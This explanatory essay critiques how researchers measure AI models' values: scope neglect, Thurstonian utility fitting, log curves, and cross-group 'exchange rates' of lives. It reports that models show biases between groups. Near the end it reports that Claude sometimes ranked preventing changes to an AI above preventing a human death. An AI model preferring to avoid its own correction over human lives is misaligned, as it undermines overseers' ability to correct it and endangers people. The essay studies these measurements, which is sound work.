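An early, informal test of GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested that the way a researcher asks can produce scope neglect. The model recommended how much of its revenue a company should spend on a problem affecting some percentage of its staff. It gave the same answer for every percentage above 25 when each question came in a separate conversation, but the neglect disappeared when all the questions came in one conversation.

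Marks and Vollberg studied this effect much more carefully, using ratings from −50 to +50. When each sum of money had its own prompt, all nine chat models' ratings rose much more slowly than the sums, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o mini, whose ratings rose by at most 7% when the money increased tenfold. In some cases, the scale left little room for ratings to rise. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings for wins of up to £2 already averaged about three-quarters of the maximum, so its ratings for larger wins could be only about a third higher.

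Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the sums under two other conditions. In one, they still received the sums one at a time, but were shown their earlier ratings. In the other, they rated the whole list at once. Marks and Vollberg repeated the experiment with percentage changes in the price of a stock.

| What the model saw | Exponent for sums of money | Effect of ten times the money on the rating | Exponent for stock prices |
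|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome per prompt | 0.16–0.20 | about 1.5 times | 0.26–0.43 |
| One outcome, plus its earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times | 0.52–0.68 |
| All outcomes together | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times | 0.98–0.99 |

If the steep curves reflected a settled value for money, they should have predicted the models' choices. With an exponent of 0.2, a coin toss for £10 is worth only about 31p, so a model with that curve would take a certain 50p instead. Marks and Vollberg offered the models such gambles, and five models, including GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payout was higher than the alternative. They chose as though the value of money rose almost in a straight line with the amount, though their separate ratings hardly rose.

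The straight lines may not reflect the models' true values either. Asking for a list of ratings may encourage a model to spread its answers across the scale. But spacing them evenly would have produced a flattening curve, because half of the 20 sums were £2 or less. A win of £2 would then have scored about half as much as a win of £12, whereas in the fitted curves it scored about a fifth as much. The models evidently took account of the size of each sum, but they may have done so by applying a simple rule, such as four points for every pound, which a model can follow without caring about money at all.

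Marks and Vollberg conclude that the models construct a valuation when asked rather than looking up a stored one. That fits the results well, especially because the ratings also became more linear, though less so, when only the earlier ratings were added and the format stayed the same. Individual runs in that condition varied a lot around the average, with some almost straight and others nearly flat after the smallest sums. A researcher would have reported a strongly concave value for money from the separate ratings alone, but almost no concavity from the lists alone.

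The result may not carry over to lives. The largest sum was only 60 times the smallest, so proportional ratings fitted easily on the scale. If a list contained both one life and a million lives, and the million scored 50, a proportional rating for the single life would be 0.00005. A model might well rate every rescue close to the maximum rather than rate a single life near zero. Its ratings would then barely change with the number of lives, even though all the numbers were in the list. Marks and Vollberg also asked how an outcome would feel, which is a poor guide to how much good a rescue does.

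Comparing outcomes evidently doesn't remove all the flattening in how models value lives. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's study compared two outcomes at a time, and the resulting scores still flattened as the number of people rose, although the scoring method may have contributed.

### Dilemmas shown as images

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how sensitive models are to numbers of lives. They gave six models that can process images dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. Each dilemma appeared as plain text, as a video-game-style image with the description written in it, or as a detailed caption that the model had written from that image.

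In the text version, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act in about 10% of cases when ten people would die for each one saved, and in about 60% when the ratio was reversed. With images, it acted in 30% to 35% of cases regardless of the ratio. Images also made Qwen3-VL-8B less sensitive to the difference between saving one person and five. The models could read the numbers, since all of them could transcribe the text in the images with over 95% similarity to the original. Most models responded to the captions much as they did to the plain text, so the extra detail in the scenes doesn't explain the change.

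A flat response is not always a mistake, because a model that refuses to sacrifice anyone will give the same answer at every ratio. But LLaVA-v1.6-34B was not following such a rule consistently, since it seldom acted in the text version and almost always acted when it saw an image, whatever the ratio. For Llama, the lives at stake were the same in both versions but influenced its decision only in the text version. Diminishing value cannot explain that difference, because a person's life is worth the same whether it is shown in an image or described in text.

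The ratios were no greater than ten to one, so the failure also has little to do with difficulty grasping huge numbers. The models may have responded to other features of the scene instead, much as Kahneman's respondents may have responded to a single oil-soaked bird. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B behaved more consistently across text and images than the 8B version, so the problem may be smaller in more capable models.

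## How scoring choices can turn linear values into a logarithmic curve

An AI model could read every number correctly, value each life equally and still end up with a logarithmic value curve because of how researchers turn its choices into scores. The usual method, from *Utility Engineering*, first uses a Thurstonian model to estimate a utility for each outcome from the pattern of choices, then fits a logarithmic curve to the utilities of different quantities of the same thing. The first step alone can turn linear values into a curve.

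### From choices to utilities

Each question describes two outcomes, labeled A and B, and asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model must answer with one letter. The main experiments used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. These form 124,750 possible pairs, of which Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965, or about 7%. They estimated provisional utilities from random pairs, then concentrated on pairs whose estimated utilities were close and on outcomes that had appeared in few questions.

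The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order, because some models favor one letter. GPT-4o picked A when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and picked A again when the two swapped places. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns the $3,000 answers into a 50% preference.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking the same letter. In support, they found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices. But a model with a weak preference would give the same answers if its habit of picking A were stronger than the preference. A score of 50% therefore shows that two outcomes are close in value, but not necessarily equal.

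The next step is to fit the Thurstonian model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927. A computer adjusts each outcome's mean utility μ and noise variance σ² until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible. With 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 numbers to estimate.

Only the gaps between means affect the predictions, so choices can't show which outcome has a utility of zero. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which tests whether a model's utilities stay the same in different working contexts, sets the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged. Utilities are therefore measured relative to the noise in the model's choices.

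### The log fit

For each kind of good, Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities of different quantities N:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

The slope a determines how fast utility rises. Each doubling of N adds about 0.69a. The level b is the utility of a single unit. The goods included human lives grouped by country or religion, animals grouped by species, and the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems.

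They dropped a good from the later analysis if the mean squared error of its fit was above 0.05. An error of 0.05 means a typical miss of about 0.22, on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3.

The threshold is less strict for goods whose utility changes little. Suppose utility rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 10 units of a good, and a researcher measures it at seven quantities, each the same multiple of the one before. If utility rises by 2 points in total, the best-fitting logarithmic curve has an error of about 0.12, so the good is excluded. If it rises by only 1 point, the error is about 0.03 and the good is kept. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, Kimi K2.5's utility rose by even less, 0.54, between saving 2 people and saving 60.

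A good can also pass when another flattening curve fits it better. In the same example, a square-root curve that rose by 2 points would have an error of about 0.04.

The paper's illustration of the log fit shows GPT-4o's utilities for giving between 0.1 and 10 quality-adjusted life years to each of 13 recipients, including Joe Biden, Beyoncé, a middle-class American and an AI agent. The logarithmic curves fit the utilities very closely. But each curve shows growing amounts of wellbeing for a single recipient, so the figure is not evidence about how utility grows with the number of people saved.

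An early version of *Utility Engineering*, from February 2025, presented the log fit in its main text. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year moved the fit to an appendix but kept the formula, the threshold and the figure. It also added a discussion of limitations, which doesn't cover whether noise in the choices could produce the logarithmic shape.

### How proportional noise produces a logarithm

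Suppose a chooser values saving N lives at exactly N, but has only a rough impression of each number. As in Weber's law, its errors are proportional to the number. Its impression of N is N·e^(sε), where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and s sets the size of the errors. If s is 0.3, about two-thirds of its impressions of 1,000 fall between 740 and 1,350.

The chooser picks N over M when its impression of N is larger:

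N·e^(sε₁) > M·e^(sε₂)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

ln(N) + sε₁ > ln(M) + sε₂

The difference between two independent standard normal draws has a standard deviation of √2. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of picking N is therefore:

P(N over M) = Φ( ln(N/M) / (s√2) )

Now compare this with a Thurstonian model that gives every outcome the same noise σ, the version used in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026):

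P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / (σ√2) )

The two formulas match exactly if μ(N) = (σ/s)·ln(N) + b, so the method returns a perfect logarithmic curve for a chooser whose values are linear. The slope a equals σ/s, so it depends on how precisely the chooser perceives numbers. With σ set to 1, a chooser with an s of 0.3 gets a slope of 3.3 and one with an s of 0.1 gets a slope of 10, although both value every life equally.

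The chooser would make the same choices if it valued N lives at √N or N² instead of linearly, because the larger impression would still have the larger value. A chooser that perceived numbers perfectly but valued N lives at ln(N), with equal noise at every quantity, could also produce the same frequencies. Comparisons between different numbers of lives can't distinguish these choosers, although the thousandth life counts far less than the first under √N and far more under N².

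The noise could also affect the valuation instead of the number. Suppose the utility of saving N lives has a mean of exactly N and a standard deviation of sN. Then:

P(N over M) = Φ( (N − M) / (s√(N² + M²)) )

The table compares this chooser with the one that misperceives numbers, with s at 0.3 for both.

| Choice | Picks the larger number, with noisy perception | Picks the larger number, with noisy valuation |
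|---|---|---|
| 110 lives or 100 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| 150 lives or 100 | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| 200 lives or 100 | 94.9% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 lives or 100 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,100 lives or 1,000 | 58.9% | 58.9% |

An option that saves 200 lives is chosen over one that saves 100 about 94% of the time, but 1,100 lives are chosen over 1,000 only 59% of the time. An analyst who treats these percentages as measures of how strongly the larger option is preferred will conclude that the later 100 lives are worth much less, even though both choosers value them the same as the earlier 100.

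At this noise level, the two choosers' frequencies always differ by less than 2 percentage points. With 20 answers per question, chance alone can easily shift a frequency near 95% by 5 points. Mazeika and colleagues let every outcome have its own noise, so their model could describe either chooser almost equally well using means that rise logarithmically with N and constant noise, or means that rise linearly with N and noise proportional to N.

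Capable models are unlikely to make proportional errors in reading numbers, since even small models compare numbers written in ordinary digits almost perfectly. But proportional noise can arise without any misreading. Suppose a model compares saving N people with saving M elephants, and the value it places on one person or one elephant varies by about 30% from question to question. When that value is multiplied by N or M, the total also varies by about 30%. The fitted utilities would then be logarithmic in both N and M, even though the model read both numbers correctly and valued each person equally.

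The underlying problem is that how consistently someone makes a choice is different from how much the choice matters. Almost anyone would take $11 over $10 every time, though only a dollar is at stake. The same person might waver for weeks between two careers that would lead to very different lives. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this objection to a common way of training language models on human feedback. The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Thurstonian model, to infer how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. In the paper's experiments, the inferred values poorly predicted the ratings that people gave directly.

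### When choices are nearly deterministic

The strength of a preference is even harder to infer from its consistency when a model's answers rarely vary. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o picked its preferred outcome 90.3% of the time on average, so for many pairs it must have given the same answer nearly every time.

If a model picks one outcome in all 20 answers, the gap in utility could be almost any size above a minimum. A model that would choose that outcome 86% of the time would still give 20 identical answers about 5% of the time. That preference corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations of the combined noise, but a gap of 5 or 500 standard deviations would also fit the answers. Asking more times raises the minimum only slowly, since 100 identical answers would be compatible with any preference above about 97%. Mazeika and colleagues found that collecting more than 20 answers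 had little effect on the utilities. That suggests the estimates are stable, but they could still reflect how consistently the model chooses an outcome instead of how much it values it.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) sets out the standard way of fitting such models, which penalizes utilities that make the observed choices improbable. For a choice that never varies, the penalty is −ln Φ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two options' utilities, measured in standard deviations of the combined noise. The penalty is only about 0.001 at a gap of 3, so widening the gap to 6 barely improves the fit. The estimates can then depend on their starting values, on when the computer stops adjusting them, or on extra constraints that keep them from growing forever.

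Buchanan and Foster show the same problem in the way language models produce text. A model scores each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the word with the highest score. Its choices then reveal only the ranking of the words, not the sizes of the differences between their scores.

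A logarithmic curve can appear even when the data contain only a ranking. Suppose a model compares saving 10, 100 and 1,000 people, answers each comparison equally often, and always picks the larger number. It picks 100 over 10 as often as it picks 1,000 over 100, so a fitting method that treats all three outcomes alike will put the value of 100 exactly halfway between the values of 10 and 1,000, as a logarithmic curve does. If the researcher had asked about 10, 505 and 1,000 people instead, the model would have given the same answers, but the method would have put 505 halfway and produced a straight line. The shape of the curve therefore comes entirely from the quantities the researcher chose.

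A larger set of outcomes provides more information. If a model chooses inconsistently between saving 100 people and some unrelated outcome, and also between that outcome and saving 300 people, the two comparisons together limit the gap in estimated utility between saving 100 and saving 300. Mazeika and colleagues collected many such comparisons by concentrating on close pairs. But each comparison still measures how consistently the model chooses, so noise that grows in proportion to the quantity would turn linear values into a logarithmic curve across the whole set.

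Researchers can avoid the limits of 20 answers by reading the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A and B, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does. These probabilities can distinguish a preference of 99% from one of 99.99%. They measure the model's confidence more finely, but whether confidence reflects how much is at stake is an open question.

High accuracy on new choices doesn't establish the shape of a model's value curve either. GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of comparisons that the fitting hadn't used, compared with 50.3% for a chooser that answered at random. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, all 28 fits were more than 85% accurate. These scores count a prediction as correct if the outcome with the higher utility is the one the model usually picks. Replacing every utility with its cube would stretch the scale drastically without changing any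 prediction. The accuracy is therefore good evidence only that models rank outcomes coherently.

### Sums of money in the wrong order

Even the ranking contains some mistakes. A critic who reran the released code found that the fitted utilities sometimes placed $600,000 above $800,000. In the critic's experience, models get such comparisons right when asked directly, so the mistake probably comes from the fitting. The fitting uses only a small share of the possible pairs, so two similar sums may never be compared with each other. Their utilities then depend on comparisons with other outcomes, and a few odd answers in those comparisons can reverse their order.

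The critic worried that such errors would spread. If the fitted utility of one sum is too high, the utilities that depend on comparisons with it will be too high as well. The critic suggested entering the obvious comparisons in advance, so that more of a good always ranks above less of it.

Mantas Mazeika, the paper's lead author, answered that the sums come out in approximately the right order and that some swaps are expected with noisy data. When his team compared every pair, the sums were often all in the correct order. The smaller sample was a compromise between accuracy and cost, and he recalled that its utilities correlated at above 0.9 with those from the full set. He also said that the results are utilities that explain a language model's preferences quite well, not "the" utilities of the model.

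Mazeika is right that a few swaps don't discredit the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman's scores for lives and animals were in almost perfect order, so swaps aren't inevitable. But the shape of a value curve depends on how the gaps between utilities change, which is harder to estimate than the order. On a logarithmic curve, going from $600,000 to $800,000 adds only about an eighth as much utility as a tenfold increase. Errors large enough to rank $600,000 above $800,000 would make the curve's shape unreliable over a narrow range, although a broad trend from $10 to $1 million could still hold.

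The critic's remedy would put the values in the right order but do little to correct the shape of the curve, because it adds comparisons whose answers are certain, and those give almost no information about how far apart two values are.

### The case for reading the curve as value

Mazeika has also defended the log fit, pointing out that the Thurstonian model did not force the utilities to be logarithmic. It estimates each outcome separately and has no rule connecting the utility of 100 lives to that of 1,000. The utilities could have formed a straight line or no clear pattern, and he finds it interesting that they came so close to a logarithm. He compares this with the paper's finding that larger models discount future money along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to do.

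This answers the suspicion that the researchers created the shape by choosing to fit a logarithm. The close fits show that the consistency of the models' choices depends more on the ratio between two quantities than on the difference. But the same method also produces a perfect logarithmic curve, without imposing one, for the chooser with proportional noise, whose values are linear. One would expect these fits if further units were worth less to the model, but also if its noise grew with the quantity.

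Gambles provide better evidence that the utilities are cardinal. Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, among the outcomes and estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices. They compared this estimate with the average utility of the lottery's possible results, weighted by probability. If a model maximizes expected utility and the scale is right, the two should be equal.

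The average error shrank as models became more capable. Its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.87. The correlation was −0.68 for events whose probabilities the model had to judge for itself. In one such case, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

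Unlike accuracy on new choices, this test depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 0 and 2, and a coin toss between them has a utility of 1, as expected utility requires. Squaring every utility would keep the order, but the outcomes would now have utilities of 0 and 4, which average 2, while the toss would still have a utility of 1. A scale that ranks outcomes correctly but gets the gaps badly wrong should therefore fail the test.

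It is less clear how much support the trend gives. Smaller models choose more erratically, which makes their utilities less accurate, so their errors would be larger even if they treated gambles as larger models do. The errors are also far from zero, ranging from roughly 0.3 to 1 for the lotteries with stated probabilities. If Zhou and Ackerman's scale is comparable, 0.3 is more than half the gap between saving 2 people and saving 60. A stronger test would check whether the fitted scale predicts a model's choices between gambles better than a stretched version of that scale.

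The gambles that Mazeika and colleagues describe involve money and public events such as elections, and none vary the number of lives saved. A scale that works for money could still be wrong for lives, because the noise in a model's choices may grow with quantity for one but not the other.

A coin toss between saving 10 people and saving 1,000 would show whether the logarithmic curve measures the value the model places on lives. If it does, the toss is as good to the model as saving 100 people for certain, because 100 is halfway between 10 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. If the model values every life equally and maximizes expected value, the toss is as good as saving 505 for certain.

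## How weak sensitivity to numbers inflates exchange rates between groups

In February 2025, *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also appeared to value Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, Chinese lives above American ones, and one atheist's life as much as ten Christian lives.

Mazeika and colleagues inferred how many Americans GPT-4o would give up, rather than asking it directly. They used its choices between outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country from a terminal illness and saving some number in another. They fitted a logarithmic curve for each country and used the curves to calculate how many people from each would have equal utility. The result is an *exchange rate*, the number of units of one kind that has the same fitted value as one unit of another kind.

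GPT-4o's exchange rate of ten to one can come from a mild preference between the two countries if the model hardly responds to the number of people saved. The rate alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o placed very little value on American lives.

### From two curves to one ratio

Suppose the curves for groups X and Y have slopes a_X and a_Y and levels b_X and b_Y. Saving N people from X is worth as much as saving M people from Y when:

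a_Y·ln(M) + b_Y = a_X·ln(N) + b_X

Solving for M gives:

M = exp((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y) · N^(a_X/a_Y)

If both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate M/N is exp(Δb/a), where Δb = b_X − b_Y is the extra utility the model assigns to saving one person from X instead of one from Y. The table keeps Δb at 0.46 and changes only the slope.

| Slope | Utility added by saving ten times as many people | Exchange rate |
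|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 99 to 1 |

The model's preference for one person from X over one from Y is the same in every row. At a slope of 0.2, saving ten times as many people adds 0.46, which equals the gap between X and Y, so it takes ten people from Y to match one from X. If the slope were zero, no number of people from Y would be enough, however slight the preference for X.

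An exchange rate of ten to one can reflect only a small difference in how often the model chooses each group. The next table gives the chance that the model saves one person from X, assuming the combined noise in the two utilities has a standard deviation of 1.

| Alternative to saving one person from X | Slope of 1 | Slope of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving 1 person from Y | 68% | 68% |
| Saving 10 people from Y | 3% | 50% |
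| Saving 100 people from Y | almost 0% | 32% |

With the shallow slope, the model is equally likely to save one person from X or ten others, and it still picks the one person about a third of the time when the alternative is saving 100. That is a bad way to choose, but most of the problem comes from the model's weak response to numbers.

The published rates for GPT-4o don't include the slopes, so we can't tell how much of the ratio came from a weak response to numbers. Shallow slopes do occur in newer models. In Zhou and Ackerman's ranking of animals and people for Kimi K2.5, going from 2 humans saved to 60 raised the score by 0.54, which implies a slope of about 0.16. For DeepSeek V3.2, the score rose from −2.57 for saving one Christian to +2.49 for saving 1,000, a slope of about 0.73. A gap of 0.46 between two groups would give an exchange rate of 18 to 1 with Kimi's slope, but less than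 2 to 1 with DeepSeek's.

A shallow slope also magnifies errors in the estimated gap. If the estimate is too large by 0.1, the exchange rate is too high by about 11% at a slope of 1, 65% at a slope of 0.2, and 172% at a slope of 0.1.

### When the slopes differ

If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on how many people are in danger. If the curve for X has a slope of 0.2, the curve for Y has a slope of 0.4, and the gap at one life is again 0.46 in favor of X, the formula becomes M = 3.16·√N.

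| People saved from X | Equally valued number from Y | People from Y per person from X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

This model favors X in small rescues and Y in large ones, so no single exchange rate describes how it values lives in the two groups. Reporting only the first row would make it look biased against Y, and reporting only the last would make it look biased against X.

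The exchange rate also depends on which group the comparison starts from. Starting with one person from X, the curves give the same value to 3.2 people from Y. Starting with one person from Y, they give the same value to a tenth of a person from X, which implies a rate of ten to one. *Utility Engineering* combined forward and backward comparisons into a single rate for each pair. If it used a geometric mean, as it did to pool rates across models, the rate here would be 5.6 to 1, which matches neither comparison.

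### Measurements on newer models

Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous writer, ran the released exchange-rate code on models that came out after GPT-4o. The first round, published in October 2025, compared groups by race, sex, religion and immigration status, and a second round a month later compared political affiliations.

Most models showed large gaps in the first round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person one-eighth as much as saving a Black person and one-eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally but valued white people about one-twentieth as much as the others. All the models preferred saving women to saving men, GPT-5 Mini by 4.35 to 1. Only Grok 4 Fast valued lives almost equally across both race and sex.

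The most extreme rate came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which valued undocumented immigrants roughly 7,000 times as much as officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. At a slope of 0.2, that rate corresponds to a utility gap of about 1.8. At a slope of 1, the gap would have to be 8.9, but most of the utilities in *Utility Engineering* fall between −3 and 3, so a fairly shallow slope must have contributed to the rate. Even a gap of 1.8 would be a strong preference, since under the noise assumed above the model would choose the immigrant over the officer about 96% of the time.

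Zhou and Ackerman's scores suggest much smaller gaps between some religious groups. For GLM-5.1, saving one Christian scored −2.26, one atheist −2.19 and one Buddhist −2.18. Saving 1,000 Buddhists scored +2.06, which implies a slope of about 0.61 against the natural log of the number saved. If the other two curves have the same slope, one atheist is worth about 1.12 Christians to this model, compared with ten for GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3.2 slightly preferred saving the Christian. The studies used different models and different lists of outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are fairer.

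Some later work follows the exchange-rate method but doesn't vary quantities. The *AI Values Dashboard* from the Center for AI Safety, whose researchers led the original study, asks models to choose between two prominent people, companies or countries. The models include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For countries, it asks which one the model would rather see gain influence and which it trusts more to be a force for good. A model could distrust a government and still value its citizens' lives as much as anyone's.

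The dashboard converts the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A lead of 400 points means that the model picks one country ten times for every time it picks the other. This ratio can't be converted into numbers of lives because none of the questions mention how many lives are at stake.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) suggests expressing exchange rates between groups as odds. In one of its small tests of realistic decisions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off favored a public-housing zone over a wealthier one in 86% of runs, or odds of about six to one. Under a logistic choice model, which is similar to the Thurstonian model, these odds would equal the exchange rate if utility had a slope of 1 in the logarithm of the number of people. If the slope were 0.2, meaning weaker sensitivity to numbers, the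 same 86% would imply an exchange rate of more than 8,000 to 1.

### What a shallow slope means morally

Suppose a model has an exchange rate of ten Americans to one Japanese person, with a slope of 0.2. If the slope reflects a considered view that each additional life matters less, the model would knowingly let nine Americans die to save one Japanese person. It would also value each additional Japanese life less, so saving ten Japanese people would score only 0.46 more than saving one. The model's main error would be its view about numbers, which conflicts with giving each person equal weight. Its favoritism would be milder, but would determine who suffers most from that error.

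If the model is instead neglecting numbers, it doesn't hold such a view. Almost any slight preference would produce a large ratio, even one between left-handed and right-handed people. Making the model take proper account of the numbers could raise the slope to 1 and reduce the exchange rate from 10 to 1.6 without changing its preference between the countries. The fault would then be closer to carelessness than to contempt, though an adviser that neglects numbers could cause just as many deaths.

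The slope could also be an artifact of scoring, which might make the charge of discrimination either stronger or weaker. Suppose the model values every Japanese life at v_J and every American life at v_A, and the logarithmic shape comes only from errors that grow in proportion to the number saved. The fitted gap in level is then a·ln(v_J/v_A), where a is the slope. Dividing by a and exponentiating gives an exchange rate of exactly v_J/v_A. Although the fitted curve would have the wrong shape, a rate of ten to one would mean that the model really does value a Japanese life ten times as much as an American one, and that weak sensitivity to numbers had not inflated the rate.

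Other problems with the scoring would make the exchange rate itself unreliable. For example, if too few comparisons link the two countries, most of the ratio could come from an error in the estimated gap between them, and the model might have only a trivial preference or none.

If the gap is real, the model favors one group even when the numbers are equal. That remains a concern whatever explains the slope, and fixing the model's response to numbers would leave this part of the problem in place. Choosing one group 68% of the time could affect a great many people if hospitals or aid agencies relied on the model's advice. If a developer set the temperature to zero, so that the model always gave its most likely answer, even a slight preference could decide every tie.

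### The dispute over the prompts

The gap itself depends on how a model understands the question. *Utility Engineering* asked which "implied state of the world" a model would prefer. The critic who found $600,000 ranked above $800,000 argued that, because of this wording, models may treat the options as two pieces of news instead of a choice about whom to save.

In the critic's first example, GPT-4o-mini had to choose between $30 and saving one Muslim from a terminal illness. It chose the money 68% of the time when the rescue was listed first. Its explanation was that the money would bring a tangible benefit, with no sign that it had recognized the person would die. The choice makes some sense if the options are read as news, because people recover from serious illnesses every day, whereas an unexpected gift of $30 is unusual.

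Mazeika tried the same prompt and found that the model chose the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic then reran it, the model sometimes favored the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10. Mazeika also pointed out that nearly all the sums of money were at the bottom of the fitted rankings. The example is therefore poor evidence that models value money over lives, but the critic had offered it mainly to show how a model might misread the question.

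News that someone was saved can also imply other facts about the world. The critic compared hearing that someone in Nigeria had survived malaria with hearing the same about someone in the United States. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so the main news is that the person survived, but in the United States the report might be a sign of an outbreak. Someone could therefore prefer the Nigerian news while valuing both lives equally. Mazeika answered that the study specified only a terminal illness, and people die of those everywhere. That weakens the analogy, though models might still associate different countries with different levels of need or medical care.

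To test the idea, the critic rewrote the options to state who would live and who would die. One choice was between 600 Christians surviving while 500 Muslims died and 500 Muslims surviving while 600 Christians died. With this wording, GPT-4o-mini almost always chose a life over $30. The gaps between religions and between nationalities also became much smaller in both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, although the exchange rates did not fall to one to one.

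Mazeika replied that the original prompts were meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, and that prompts describing different states should produce different utilities. But if a model already read the original question as a choice of whom to save, and counted each death as exactly as bad as the corresponding rescue was good, adding the deaths to the prompt would double the difference between the options without moving the point at which the model was indifferent. The large change suggests that the models either read the original question differently or have valuations that depend heavily on wording.

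Mazeika also said that the terminal-illness prompts made the choice clear by describing people "who would otherwise die". The critic doubted that the published chart came from prompts with that phrase, because the released plotting code appeared to load results from an earlier version without the phrase. The two never settled this, though Mazeika had said that adding the phrase barely changed the sizes of the utilities.

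Spelling out the deaths could have narrowed the gaps by reducing favoritism or by making the models more sensitive to numbers. A smaller Δb and a larger a both bring exp(Δb/a) closer to one, so researchers would need to report the slopes to distinguish the two effects.

Mazeika agreed that the models have no single utility function. He said his team planned to add results showing that exchange rates came much closer to one when models reasoned before answering. He compared the difference to fast and slow thinking in people. Reasoning could make a model more sensitive to the numbers or more likely to apply the principle that people deserve equal treatment. In either case, the large rates would be a poor guide to models that reason before they act, but they might still matter when a model answers immediately.

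Exchange rates still depend on context when models reason. The models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reasoned before each choice, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions when writing a school essay, two when writing a video script, and none in the other three contexts.

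*LLMs Contain Multitudes* calculates exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set to zero, so its rates are not comparable with the figure of ten Americans to one Japanese person. If preventing a death in one region has a utility of 2.00 and preventing a death in another has a utility of 1.54, the rate is 1.3. Logarithmic curves with a slope of 0.2 would turn the same gap of 0.46 into a rate of ten. But a ratio of utilities can change sharply when the second utility is close to zero. This instability may explain why one pair in twenty shifted more than 75-fold for Claude, and it makes the median more informative than the extremes.

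*Utility Engineering* found that utilities stayed stable when the prompt changed language, punctuation, phrasing or answer labels, or came after a long software task. This is compatible with the result in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, where overall rankings also stayed similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. A correlation over a whole list can stay high while the gap between two neighboring outcomes changes. When utility rises slowly with quantity, even a small change in that gap can greatly alter an exchange rate.

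### Whether preferred outcomes make models work harder

A model could consistently choose one outcome over another on a questionnaire without doing anything to bring it about. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman checked whether seven models did better work when success would lead to an outcome they preferred. The models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a given religion, if the model's work won.

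Each comparison used two versions of the same task, one promising an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. The outcomes involved people of different religions or nationalities, animals, or political policies. Three other AI models judged which piece of writing was better without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The 8,400 pairs covered 28 combinations of model and task.

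Excluding ties, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations showed a reliable improvement. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested other changes to the prompt, to make sure that the tasks and judges could detect better or worse work.

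| Comparison | Win rate for the first version | Combinations with a reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Told it is "world-class" or told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

Models also did worse when success would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against a version with no sponsor. Judges missing differences in quality, or models already doing their best, therefore can't explain why the study found no effect from preferred outcomes. The confidence interval still allows a small effect, and the study didn't include the most advanced models of the time.

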